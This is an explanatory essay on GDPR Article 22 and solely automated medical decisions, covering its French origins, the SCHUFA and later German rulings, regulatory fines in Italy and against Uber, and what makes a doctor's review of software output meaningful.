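# The EU rule against solely automated medical decisions, and whether a doctor in the loop protects patients

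## What the rule says and where it comes from

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about people made by a computer alone. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2016, and it has applied in every member state since May 2018. In medicine, people often summarize Article 22 as requiring that no medical decision rest on an algorithm alone and that the doctor tell the patient about the algorithm. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 545*, a 2021 proposal before the French parliament, states the first requirement almost word for word and cites Article 22 as its basis.

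Article 22 of the GDPR is narrower than the popular version of the rule. It has exceptions, and it does not require anyone to inform the patient. That duty comes from other articles of the GDPR and, in France, from national health law. Article 22 does not mention medicine, and it covers banks, employers and tax offices as well as hospitals. Both the popular version and the legal one are based on the assumption that a human who takes part in a decision protects the person it concerns.

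The software does several kinds of work. Triage software takes the symptoms and vital signs a nurse enters and returns a score that ranks the patient by urgency. Image-reading software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram or chest X-ray, or sorts whole examinations into normal and abnormal. Risk prediction software uses existing hospital records to estimate the chance of a future event, such as sepsis in the next few hours. Text-drafting tools, which run on large language models, write letters or reports for a clinician to sign. Vendors sell most of these products as decision support, meaning that a clinician should weigh the output before deciding. Some image-reading software also does autonomous reading, which means it issues certain results, usually the ones it marks normal, without a clinician looking at them.

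Two other bodies of EU law apply to the same products. The AI Act of 2024 regulates the sale and use of AI systems according to their risk, and it places its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. Medical device law requires software with a medical purpose to be safe and to perform as its manufacturer claims, both before and after it reaches the market. Article 22 instead regulates how an institution makes a decision about a particular person.

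### The four paragraphs

Article 22(1) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gives the data subject a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The data subject is the person the data describe, which in medical care is the patient.

Paragraph 1 applies only when a decision concerns an identifiable person, has a serious effect, and is made without a human playing a real part in it. It does not apply when a radiologist reads the scan herself and treats the software's markings as one clue among others. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, place all decision support outside paragraph 1.

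Paragraph 2 lifts the restriction in three situations. The first is when the decision is necessary for a contract between the data subject and the controller (whoever decides why and how to process personal data, usually the hospital or practice). The second is when an EU or national law both authorises the decision and lays down safeguards for the person's rights and interests. The third is when the person has explicitly consented to the decision.

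Paragraph 3 requires a controller that relies on the contract or consent exception to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express his or her point of view and contest the decision. For example, a patient who has agreed to let software rank her on a waiting list may demand that somebody at the hospital look at her case. She may also present facts about her that the software lacked and dispute the ranking. For decisions that a law authorises, the GDPR leaves the choice of safeguards to that law. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, point out that the GDPR does not indicate which safeguards would be suitable.

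They also point out that the article gives humans two different roles. Under paragraph 1, a human must take part before a decision is made. Under paragraph 3, the software decides, and a human gets involved only if the person asks. A patient therefore ordinarily has a doctor involved without doing anything, but under an exception she has to know that software made the decision and then complain.

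Paragraph 4 matters most in medicine because it covers the special categories of personal data, including health data, to which Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection. A solely automated decision may not rest on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases the controller must have suitable safeguards. A private clinic therefore cannot rely on its contract with the patient alone. A hospital also cannot rely on the provision of care, the ground that ordinarily lets it handle health data, because paragraph 4 does not list it.

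Lazcoz and de Hert cite another scholar's comparison of Article 22 to a Swiss cheese with giant holes. The comparison fits credit and online shopping, but in medicine paragraph 4 closes some of the holes.

### Prohibition or right

Paragraph 1 is worded as a right, and the holder of a right can ordinarily choose whether to use it. On that reading, a hospital could let software reject specialist referrals until a patient objected, and would then have to decide that patient's case another way. If paragraph 1 is a prohibition, the same practice is unlawful from the first referral unless an exception covers it. Thouvenin and colleagues explain that a regulator can fine the hospital under a prohibition even if the decision harmed nobody, whereas under a right the hospital faces legal consequences only if it refuses to honour an objection.

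Data protection authorities have read the article as a prohibition since February 2018, when the Article 29 Working Party, the body in which they then met, finalised its guidelines on it. They do so mainly because a prohibition protects people by default, including the patient who never learns that software decided her case and so cannot object. The text also gives this reading some support. The GDPR's preamble lists the situations in which such decisions "should be allowed", which implies that they are not allowed in others. Explicit consent would be an odd exception to a right that the patient must invoke, since a patient who consents was not going to invoke it. Some scholars add that the European Parliament's draft contained a right to "object" to profiling, and that the final text omits the verb. Ireland's Data Protection Commission gives the public the same reading in *Your rights in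 relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, which presents the exceptions as the only cases in which the law permits such processing.

Thouvenin and colleagues accept that most scholars read Article 22 as a prohibition, but they think that its purpose and its fit with the AI Act, then still a proposal, on balance favour reading it as a right. They also fairly criticise one Austrian and two Dutch courts for calling paragraph 1 a prohibition without explaining why. The Austrian court did so only in passing, in a case about software for assessing jobseekers that it classed as decision support anyway.

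The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the point in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It called paragraph 1 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A hospital therefore cannot treat a patient's silence as permission.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The idea came from France, where in 1974 the press revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link the administrative files on every citizen through a single identification number. The uproar led to the data protection act of 1978. Under its opening article, computing must serve each citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberty. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes the provisions that later developed into Article 22. A court assessing a person's conduct could not base its decision at all on automatic processing that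 described the person's profile or personality. Public authorities and private firms could use such processing, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Everyone also had the right to know and dispute the data and logic that an institution used against them.

Thouvenin and colleagues recount that the EU took up the idea at France's insistence, in Article 15 of the 1995 data protection directive (95/46/EC). Bygrave quotes the two reasons the European Commission gave for it while the text was in preparation. In 1990 the Commission wrote that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that are important to them, and that they lose all influence when a powerful institution judges them only by their "data shadow". In 1992 it wrote that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.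 Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong.

Requiring a human in the decision suits the 1990 reason for the rule better than the 1992 one. If the problem is that nobody listens to the patient, it helps to require a person who can. But an official who gives the computer too much weight is already taking part in the decision, and requiring a human does not by itself make that official think. The Commission seems to have seen this. It explained that it wanted to rule out the strict application of the computer's results, that data processing might aid a decision, and that "human judgement must have its place". Its example was an employer who rejects an applicant solely on the basis of a computerised psychological test.

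Article 15 would have covered little of today's medical software. It applied only to processing that evaluated "certain personal aspects" of someone, and its examples were performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. Bygrave inferred that the aspects had to concern a person's character, and that purely physiological data such as a blood type would not normally qualify. On that reading, a program that finds tumours on scans would fall outside the article because it does not evaluate character.

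The directive also let each country choose between a prohibition and a right, because it told member states to grant a right and did not itself forbid anything. Belgium wrote a prohibition into its 1998 law. Norway, which is outside the EU but passed a similar law, gave people a right to exercise as they saw fit. Bygrave compared the provision to a house of cards because it depended on several conditions at once, and the whole right fell away if any one of them failed. The provision's record supported this comparison. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, authorities rarely enforced it, few people understood it well, and controllers could easily get around it.

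The GDPR replaced the directive with rules that bind hospitals and companies directly. Its preamble, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2016, explains that the directive's aims were still sound, but that countries had applied it differently, leaving legal uncertainty and a widespread public belief that data processing, especially online, carried significant risks. It also says that people should have control of their own data.

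Article 22 of the GDPR dropped the list of personal aspects found in Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive and made profiling just one example of automated processing. Read literally, the new wording can cover decisions based on a scan or a laboratory value. Thouvenin and colleagues note that scholars still dispute this reading, and that some would still require an evaluation of personal aspects. The GDPR also added the consent exception, made human intervention a minimum safeguard, and introduced the separate condition for health data and the other special categories.

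Parts of this may change again. In November 2025 the Commission published its Digital Omnibus, a package of reforms to the GDPR, the AI Act and several other data laws, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The package included a redesign of Article 22, but national governments, which have to agree to it, seem to have had little support for that change. Their first joint draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dates from February. It appears to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In April the Council was discussing a second draft.

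### The medical ban that France did not enact

France came close to enacting the popular version. Article 11 of its 2019 bioethics bill covered the use of algorithms in prevention, diagnosis and treatment. Berta, Dubost and colleagues (2021) write in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission spéciale*, the National Assembly committee's report on the bill, that the article was meant to protect the relationship between patient and doctor from dehumanisation and the doctor from losing autonomy in decisions. The Assembly's early changes were modest. Philippe Berta, the deputy in charge of this part of the bill, secured a clause barring anyone from adjusting an algorithm's parameters without a health professional (Berta, 2019, *Amendement n° 2322*).

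At first reading, the Senate added the ban on medical decisions based on an algorithm alone, and a requirement that a health professional supervise the entry of the patient's information into the system. In the Senate committee's report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission spéciale*, Henno, Imbert and colleagues (2021) attribute both additions to a wish to guarantee human supervision.

In the summer of 2020 the Assembly removed both. Berta (2020), in *Amendement n° 1469*, rewrote the article around duties to inform the patient beforehand and to keep the algorithm's actions traceable. In his explanatory note he also lists validation of the results by a health professional as an aim, but the three paragraphs he inserted do not require it.

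In January 2021 the Senate's committee restored the ban because it thought the guarantee deserved to stay. The full Senate then added a principle of "human guarantee" and made manufacturers responsible for it, but did not define it, as Berta and colleagues complained. A joint committee of the two chambers met on 4 February and failed to agree on the bill, mostly because its members disagreed about assisted reproduction and embryo research.

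Berta's *Amendement n° 1042* (2021) deleted the ban for the second and final time. It lists the removal first among its aims but gives no reason for it. Berta may have thought Article 22 made the ban redundant, but neither the amendment nor the committee's account of it contains that argument. *Derrière la PMA se cache l'IA*, an article in the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, describes deputies examining the provision with great discretion while assisted reproduction took up the public debate. The Assembly passed the bill on 9 June 2021, and the Act that followed in August contains a duty to inform the patient but no ban.

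The GDPR binds French hospitals in any case, so this did not free them to let software decide alone. But the Senate's sentence would have gone well beyond the GDPR. It made no exception for patients who consent, and it covered minor decisions as well as serious ones. It would have applied equally to a refusal of surgery and to a routine check-up reminder, if a reminder counts as a medical decision.

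## What counts as a decision about a patient

Whether a check-up reminder is a decision also matters under the GDPR, because Article 22(1) applies only to decisions and the regulation does not define the word. According to the preamble, a decision "may include a measure". The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) describes Bygrave's view that deciding about a person ordinarily means adopting a particular attitude or stance towards them, which he distinguishes from the steps that prepare or support the decision.

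Suppose a patient shows her doctor a mole. A camera records that it is seven millimetres wide, which is a measurement. Software combines the picture with her age and medical history and puts the chance of melanoma at 30 percent. This is profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their health. If the software then suggests a biopsy, that is a recommendation. The decision comes when a person or the software books the biopsy or sends her home.

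A hospital that groups its patients by age or gender, without predicting anything about them, does not profile them, according to Meszaros, Minari and Huys (2022) in *The future regulation of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare services*. In their examples from COVID-19 wards, software profiles a patient when it combines her diagnosis with her health records to predict how ill she will become. If the software alone determines whether she may leave the hospital, that is a solely automated decision, but if it only supports the staff who make the final choice, it is decision support. They treat a profile only as an input to a decision, but fourteen months later the EU's highest court held that a profile can also be a decision itself.

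A decision must also be serious enough for Article 22 to apply. It has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status. The data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, quoted by Davis and Schwemer, give as examples the cancellation of a contract, the denial of a housing benefit and the refusal of citizenship. The words "similarly significantly affects" extend Article 22 to decisions that don't change a person's rights but affect her life as seriously. Most medical decisions are of this second kind. Van Kolfschooten (2024) writes in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* that a skin cancer diagnosis or the choice of a breast cancer treatment has a significant, prolonged or permanent impact on the patient. Meszaros and colleagues treat healthcare decisions generally as meeting this condition. That seems too broad, because some decisions about patients, such as letting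 software choose the time of a routine blood test, hardly affect them significantly.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case is the 2023 ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA scores a consumer for its business customers by assigning her to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicting that she will behave as they did.

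A woman called OQ in the court papers applied for a loan, and the lender turned her down after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

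The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether a credit agency itself makes a solely automated decision when it automatically calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and passes it to another company, which "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to deal with that person.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA's score was itself a decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation, partly because the preamble mentions measures. It spent one paragraph on whether the decision was solely automated, noting that everyone agreed SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and that the Wiesbaden court had described the calculation as automated. On the significance of the effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that too low a score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law,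 the score is a decision because of that finding of fact. The same score would presumably not be a decision if banks glanced at it and then made up their own minds.

The Court also considered the practical consequences of counting only the bank's refusal as a decision. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA would also have escaped every condition that Article 22 attaches to automated decisions, even though its score had all but determined the outcome. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and closed it by treating the score as a decision. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 covers it. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that German law provided one, since the statute regulated only the use of a score and not its calculation.

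Davis and Schwemer had argued for much the same result a few months before the judgment. They discuss software that finds similar past cases for an official ruling on a welfare benefit, and they ask whether its output could itself be a decision. If it could, the word "solely" in Article 22 would seem to lose its point, because putting a human at the end of the process would no longer take the case outside the article. They reply that the human's own decision stays outside, and that an earlier, automated step comes within the article only if it significantly affects the person. They add that courts can then look at the effect of the automated step instead of asking whether the human's involvement was meaningful. This seems unlikely to save the courts any work, because the effect of a score depends on how closely people follow it, and a court would have to examine the human's involvement to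 measure that.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

The CJEU set no threshold, and German courts have been arguing about it since. In September 2026, Janal complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that most German civil courts had kept their old position and merely found new arguments for it.

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on four claims by people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that SCHUFA won all four appeals, but the court's reasoning partly favours the claimants. The appeal court in Dresden must now check, score by score, whether each one really decided how a bank or shop treated the person. If it did, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each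 other, and it cannot refuse merely by calling its method a business secret. The judges also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which is hard to call a decision because SCHUFA computes it only for consumers themselves and no lender acts on it.

Applicants rarely know what happened inside the bank, so the judges eased the burden of proof. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows shortly afterwards, a court presumes that the score caused it. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule and welcomes it, but objects that people can find out how the score is calculated only after it has led to a refusal of a loan or a flat. Germany has also added a provision on scoring to its data protection act, effective 20 November 2026.

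In February 2025, the CJEU returned to automated decisions in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the court clarified how a company must explain such a decision to the person concerned. The broad meaning of "decision" from the SCHUFA judgment still stands.

### Van Kolfschooten's reading for medicine

Van Kolfschooten, a health lawyer in Amsterdam, asks whether Article 22 could fill a gap in patients' rights. A patient may refuse an operation by an autonomous robot, because nobody may touch her body without her agreement, but that right does not entitle her to a human surgeon instead. It is also unclear whether her doctor must disclose every use of AI. Article 22 has practical advantages. Data protection authorities enforce it, hospitals have data protection officers, and under the GDPR, controllers should build the means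 of exercising a right into their systems. An insulin pump, for instance, could record the reason for each dose and let the patient ask for further information.

She applies the three conditions from the SCHUFA judgment to software with different degrees of automation. AI insulin systems are the most automated. She expects them to learn from a patient's sensors and fitness tracker and to deliver the dose without asking anyone. Their output is a decision, no human takes part, and the dose directly affects the body. Software that advises on who may join a clinical trial falls in the middle. She thinks this advice can be a decision even though a health professional makes the final selection, because the CJEU interpreted "decision" so broadly.

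Van Kolfschooten leaves open whether assisting tools, such as software that classifies a skin lesion as benign or malignant, make solely automated decisions. The doctor can look at the same picture and reject the classification, which suggests that the doctor makes the decision that counts, but there is growing evidence of automation bias among health professionals. She admits that the SCHUFA judgment does not resolve this, because the CJEU hardly examined the word "solely". Whether the software's output significantly affects the patient also depends on how much weight the doctor gives it. Both questions therefore depend on the professional's actual involvement, which she expects courts to assess case by case.

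Her "health-conformant reading" means that courts should interpret Article 22 in light of the values behind patients' rights, including autonomy, physical integrity and the protection of medical data. She wants conditions and safeguards for automated medical decisions rather than a blanket ban, and these might eventually develop into a separate EU-wide right for patients.

Van Kolfschooten only sketches her proposed reading in her conclusion, and she does not work through a case in which it would change the result. The values also do not always favour more human involvement. Physical integrity may be a reason to want a doctor in control, but a diabetic would be worse off if a doctor had to approve every dose from their insulin pump. Van Kolfschooten concedes that the GDPR was not meant as a health law, that patients often cannot find out whether software made a decision, and that objecting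 to automation does not guarantee a different outcome.

### Is a diagnostic score like a credit score?

There is a good argument that the SCHUFA judgment does not carry over to most diagnostic software. A bank is generally free to refuse a loan, and it may do so solely because of the score. A doctor owes the patient a duty of care independent of the software. She has to take a history, examine the patient and form a view, and she may be negligent if she adopts a wrong score without thinking. She also has information that the software lacks. On this view, even a very good score is one piece of evidence in the doctor's decision.

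The weakness of this argument is that a duty describes what doctors ought to do, whereas the CJEU looked at what banks actually did. SCHUFA had pointed out that its customers made the contractual decisions themselves, but this did not change the court's conclusion. If the doctors in a busy department follow the software in almost every case without looking further, they breach their duty of care, but the software's score is still just as decisive for the patient.

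But "almost every case" is a poor test in medicine. Banks refuse people with low scores because of the scores, whereas a competent radiologist and good software will agree on most scans because both are right, even when they work independently. A high rate of agreement therefore does not show that the radiologist draws strongly on the software. To find that out, one has to look at cases where the software is wrong, or where the doctor had reached a different view before seeing its output.

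The gap that worried the CJEU is also narrower in a hospital. OQ had to deal with two companies, and each could send her to the other. A patient usually deals with one controller, the hospital, which runs the software and employs the doctor. But a hospital that bought the software from a manufacturer may know as little about the weights as OQ's bank did. The duty of care is thus a good reason not to treat every diagnostic score as a decision, but it doesn't justify exempting all of them.

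### Waiting times, silent alerts and normal X-rays

Suppose an emergency department calls its patients in the order in which triage software ranks them. The rank is more than a recommendation, because nobody makes a further choice before the patient starts to wait. A nurse enters the data, but this does not change the rank's status because she does not judge the result. It is harder to say whether the effect is significant. A low rank may only mean an extra hour's wait for a patient with a sprained wrist, but a patient with an unrecognised heart attack may die, and the hospital cannot tell in advance which patient is which. Since Article 22 forbids such decisions from the outset, it is sensible to judge the system by the harm a wrong rank can do. Van Kolfschooten gives a more extreme example that hardly anyone would dispute, in which software refuses a patient emergency care because of her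 medical history. Article 22 probably does not apply if the nurse really reviews the rank, looking at the patient and moving her up when she seems sicker than her data indicate.

It is harder to say whether a sepsis alert has made a decision when it stays silent. The software keeps recalculating a patient's risk and alerts staff only if the risk passes a threshold, which most of the time it does not. OQ's low score lost her a loan, whereas silence ordinarily leaves the patient with the care she would have had anyway, with the nurse still taking her temperature and the doctor still doing rounds. On that reasoning, silence is not a decision, although one could argue that the software keeps deciding that nobody needs to come.

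The absence of an alert becomes a decision if the ward stops looking for sepsis in patients who haven't triggered one. There is some reason to expect this, because Van Kolfschooten cites a study in which specialists reading ambiguous mammograms took the absence of a computer prompt as reassurance that they need not call the woman back. A patient harmed this way would find that very hard to prove. The German presumption would help her little, because it requires a refusal soon after a score, and here there was no refusal and no message to staff.

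If software marks an X-ray as normal but a radiologist still reads every image, the software is decision support. Van Kolfschooten also describes systems that sort images into positive and negative and show a doctor only the borderline ones. She calls these partially automated, which is true of the system but misleading for a patient whose image the software confidently marks as normal, because no doctor is involved in that patient's case. Davis and Schwemer cite a similar point by the scholars Binns and Veale, that human involvement can vary with the stage of a process and with its outcome. Article 22 protects individuals, so a hospital cannot defend how it handled one patient's image by pointing to others that its radiologists did read.

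A normal result can end the investigation, an effect that is easy to overlook. Van Kolfschooten notes that correct and incorrect diagnoses both affect the patient significantly, since later treatment decisions rest on them. The software's result almost entirely determines what happens next in a screening programme where a healthy woman receives a letter and hears nothing more for some years. It has less influence if the patient's own doctor still examines her and can order another scan.

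### The COVID-19 risk lists in Friuli

A list of high-risk patients is a profile, but it can become a decision when a hospital uses it to determine who gets an appointment first. The best-known medical case of this kind is from Friuli Venezia Giulia, a region in north-eastern Italy. In December 2022 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined three public health authorities there €55,000 each: Friuli Occidentale, Friuli Centrale and Giuliano Isontina. According to MLex's *Three Italian healthcare providers receive GDPR fines* (2023), they had run algorithms on patients' data without a sufficient legal basis or consent, to plan medical care during the pandemic.

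Accounts of what the lists were for differ somewhat. According to Enforcement Tracker, an online database of GDPR fines, the algorithms estimated each patient's risk of complications from COVID-19 so that doctors could find the right tests and treatment in time. Van Quathem and Mele, lawyers at Covington & Burling, write that the hospitals sorted patients into risk groups and used the groups to assign them a priority class on their waiting lists. The lists were profiles if they merely alerted doctors to vulnerable patients, but they come close to SCHUFA's score if a patient's group determined her place in the queue.

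The Garante seems not to have needed an answer. Article 22 is absent from the provisions that Enforcement Tracker records for all three cases. They are:

- Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR, which requires lawful, fair and transparent processing
- Article 9, which protects health data and the other special categories
- Article 14, on informing people whose data the controller obtained from somewhere else
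- Article 35, which requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing
- Article 2-sexies of the Italian privacy code, on the use of such sensitive data in the public interest

The health authorities therefore broke the law by creating the profiles, before any decision was made and regardless of how they later used them. The Garante ordered them to erase the resulting data. The fines show that data protection law can stop a medical risk list, but they are not a precedent for Article 22.

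Regulators do use Article 22 elsewhere. In 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million under Articles 22 and 13, as the European Data Protection Board reported in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Garante also acted a year before the SCHUFA judgment, when it was much less clear that a risk score could itself be a decision. A patient put at the back of the queue by such a list could now rely on that judgment, but she would have to show that hospital staff drew strongly on the list when deciding whom to see first.

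## When a doctor's involvement counts

Article 22 covers a decision only if it is based "solely" on automated processing, and in most hospitals a doctor signs whatever the software produces. If any signature took a decision outside the article, a hospital could avoid the rule without a doctor reviewing anything, but if the doctor had to redo the whole analysis, the software would save no work. The required level of involvement must be somewhere in between. The GDPR does not define it, and the CJEU said very little about the word "solely" in the SCHUFA judgment. The main authority is still the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, usually cited as WP251.

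### The test in the 2018 guidelines

Under the guidelines, the controller must ensure that human oversight of a decision is meaningful rather than token. The person overseeing it must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines do not bind courts, but Lazcoz and de Hert write that courts have accepted the standard, though it remains hard to define.

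A reviewer's authority to overrule the software has to exist in practice as well as on paper. Suppose a hospital's protocol lets a nurse move a patient up the triage list only if a senior doctor agrees, and the senior doctor is usually in the operating theatre. The protocol gives a human the final decision, but the software's ranking stands whenever the doctor is unavailable. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority put a draft on this subject out for consultation. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the authority argued that reviewers must have genuine power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it. A doctor who could always have overruled the software but never did so when it was wrong would fail the second requirement.

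Competence depends on the task. France's health quality authority (HAS) and data protection authority (CNIL) give an example in their draft guide to AI in care, *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026). They advise against letting a medical secretary validate a software-written report of a consultation she did not attend, because she cannot notice what the software has invented. A professor of medicine who was not there would do little better, because the check depends mainly on knowing what happened in the consultation.

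A radiologist who sees only the words "normal, 97 percent" has nothing to check them against. She needs the image, and often the reason for the referral and the patient's earlier images. It is less clear whether she also needs to know how the software reached its result. Lazcoz and de Hert describe people under pressure who receive a risk ranking and cannot question the rationale behind it. A doctor with a sepsis score is partly in that position, but she can examine the patient, while a clerk with a fraud score usually cannot examine the person it concerns. In medicine, it therefore seems reasonable to read "all the relevant data" as the data about the patient, without requiring every doctor to understand the model's weights.

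### Evidence of a real review

The guidelines tell controllers to record how much humans take part in a decision, and at what stage, in the impact assessment done before risky processing. This assessment shows only what the hospital expects its doctors to do, so the software's logs are needed to find out what they actually do.

Renner and colleagues recommend that the software log every analysis with its date, time, case number, result and user, and that the hospital record whether the professional followed the result and what they did next. The hospital's contract should also guarantee it access to the logs, since the vendor may store them on its own servers. For routine monitoring, they suggest counting how many of the software's false alarms humans correct. That figure doesn't reveal tumours that both the software and the doctor missed, so they recommend separate audits of missed cases.

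The override rate is how often doctors reject the software's result. A rate of zero can mean that they missed errors or that there were none to correct, and which is more likely depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose it errs independently on 2 percent of images. A batch of 200 then has only about a 2 percent chance of containing no errors (0.98 to the power of 200), so a radiologist who changes nothing has almost certainly let an error through. If the software errs on only 0.2 percent of images, that chance rises to 67 percent, and a careful radiologist will have nothing to correct in about two batches out of three.

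Again, it is easiest to tell whether a doctor's involvement counts when the software is wrong or the doctor formed her view first. A hospital can create such cases by mixing in old images that the software is known to have misread and counting how many of the errors the radiologist catches, or by having her record her own reading of some images before she sees the software's. Both methods take time, and neither appears in the 2018 guidelines.

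### Two hundred X-rays in a session

Suppose a radiologist has to confirm 200 chest X-rays that software has already read. She sees each image next to a verdict of normal or abnormal and a draft report, which she can accept or change. Assume she needs 10 seconds to open each image, read why a colleague ordered it and sign. Assume also that the software marks 20 images as abnormal and that she spends a total of two minutes on each of those.

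If the session lasts an hour, she has 3,600 seconds, or an average of 18 per image. But the 20 abnormal images take 2,400 seconds, which leaves 1,200 seconds for the other 180 images, or less than 7 seconds each. Just opening and signing an image takes 10 seconds.

| Length of session | Average time per image | Time per image marked normal | Of which for looking at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 72 seconds | 67 seconds | 57 seconds |
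| 2 hours | 36 seconds | 27 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 1 hour | 18 seconds | 7 seconds | none |

On these assumptions, she needs 70 minutes just to handle the batch, and every second she spends looking at each normal image adds three minutes. If she finishes in less than 70 minutes, she must be signing some images without opening them or reading the request. For those patients, the software has made the decision alone, whatever her qualifications.

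Above 70 minutes, arithmetic alone can no longer show whether the radiologist's review was real. An experienced radiologist can probably recognise a plainly normal chest in a few seconds, while a faint nodule behind the heart takes longer, and EU law sets no minimum review time. The hospital could compare her current pace with her pace before it bought the software. If she used to look at a normal image for 50 seconds and now takes 17, the software may have spared her some measuring and typing, or she may have stopped searching the image herself. A very short review time can show that she did not really assess the image, but a longer one does not prove that she did, because she could spend a full minute on it and then accept the software's verdict simply because it was there.

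The example also shows why averages mislead. Patients whose images the software marked as normal get far less than the average of 18 seconds, which sounds brisk but possible. These are also the patients an unnoticed error would send home.

### What follows once the involvement is meaningful

Article 22 has no intermediate category with weaker safeguards for cursory reviews. Suppose the session lasts two hours and the radiologist looks at every image. Article 22 then does not apply, so the hospital needs neither explicit consent nor a special law, and the patients have none of the rights in paragraph 3, such as contesting the result. If the hospital cuts the session to an hour, the same software makes solely automated decisions about some of the patients, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies.

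Most medical software is decision support, so the rule doesn't cover most of it as long as doctors use it as intended. Article 22 therefore gives hospitals a reason to add just enough human involvement to avoid the rule, but no reason to add more. The SCHUFA judgment limits this incentive somewhat, because a score can itself be a decision if the doctor draws strongly on it.

One defense of the sharp line is that the rights in paragraph 3 make up for the absence of a human, and a patient whose doctor has considered her case already has a human involved. This argument works well when a family doctor uses a risk calculator with the patient present. It is weaker in radiology, where the radiologist usually does not meet the patient, so the patient cannot mention anything that the request form left out.

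The patient also cannot check whether anyone considered her case. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that people have no right to learn about, or contact, the human whose participation keeps a decision outside Article 22. They would therefore treat human involvement less as a right the individual must assert and more as something the controller must prove. The GDPR already requires controllers to comply with its principles and be able to demonstrate that they do. This approach suits medicine because the hospital, unlike the patient, has the logs, but it still depends on an authority asking to see them.

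### The Uber fine

The clearest enforcement of Article 22 so far concerns drivers. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 (Reuters, *Netherlands*, 2026) and published the decision four days later.

Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how passengers rated them. It temporarily blocked drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or had low ratings, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers could not earn through Uber. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that some of the French drivers who complained had lost their accounts on suspicion of taking needless detours to raise the fare. The European Data Protection Board dates the incidents from 2018 to 2022, whereas Gore-Langton says they began in 2020.

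The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took the drivers' case to the CNIL in 2020. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It found that the blocks were solely automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention" (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). It also found that the blocks significantly affected the drivers by cutting off their income, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

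The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. It is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4 percent. PPC Land notes that the published summary does not divide the sum between the automated decisions and the lack of information, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was for the breach of Article 22.

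Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest a suspension, and that it no longer uses automation alone to block anyone permanently. The appeal could well matter. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

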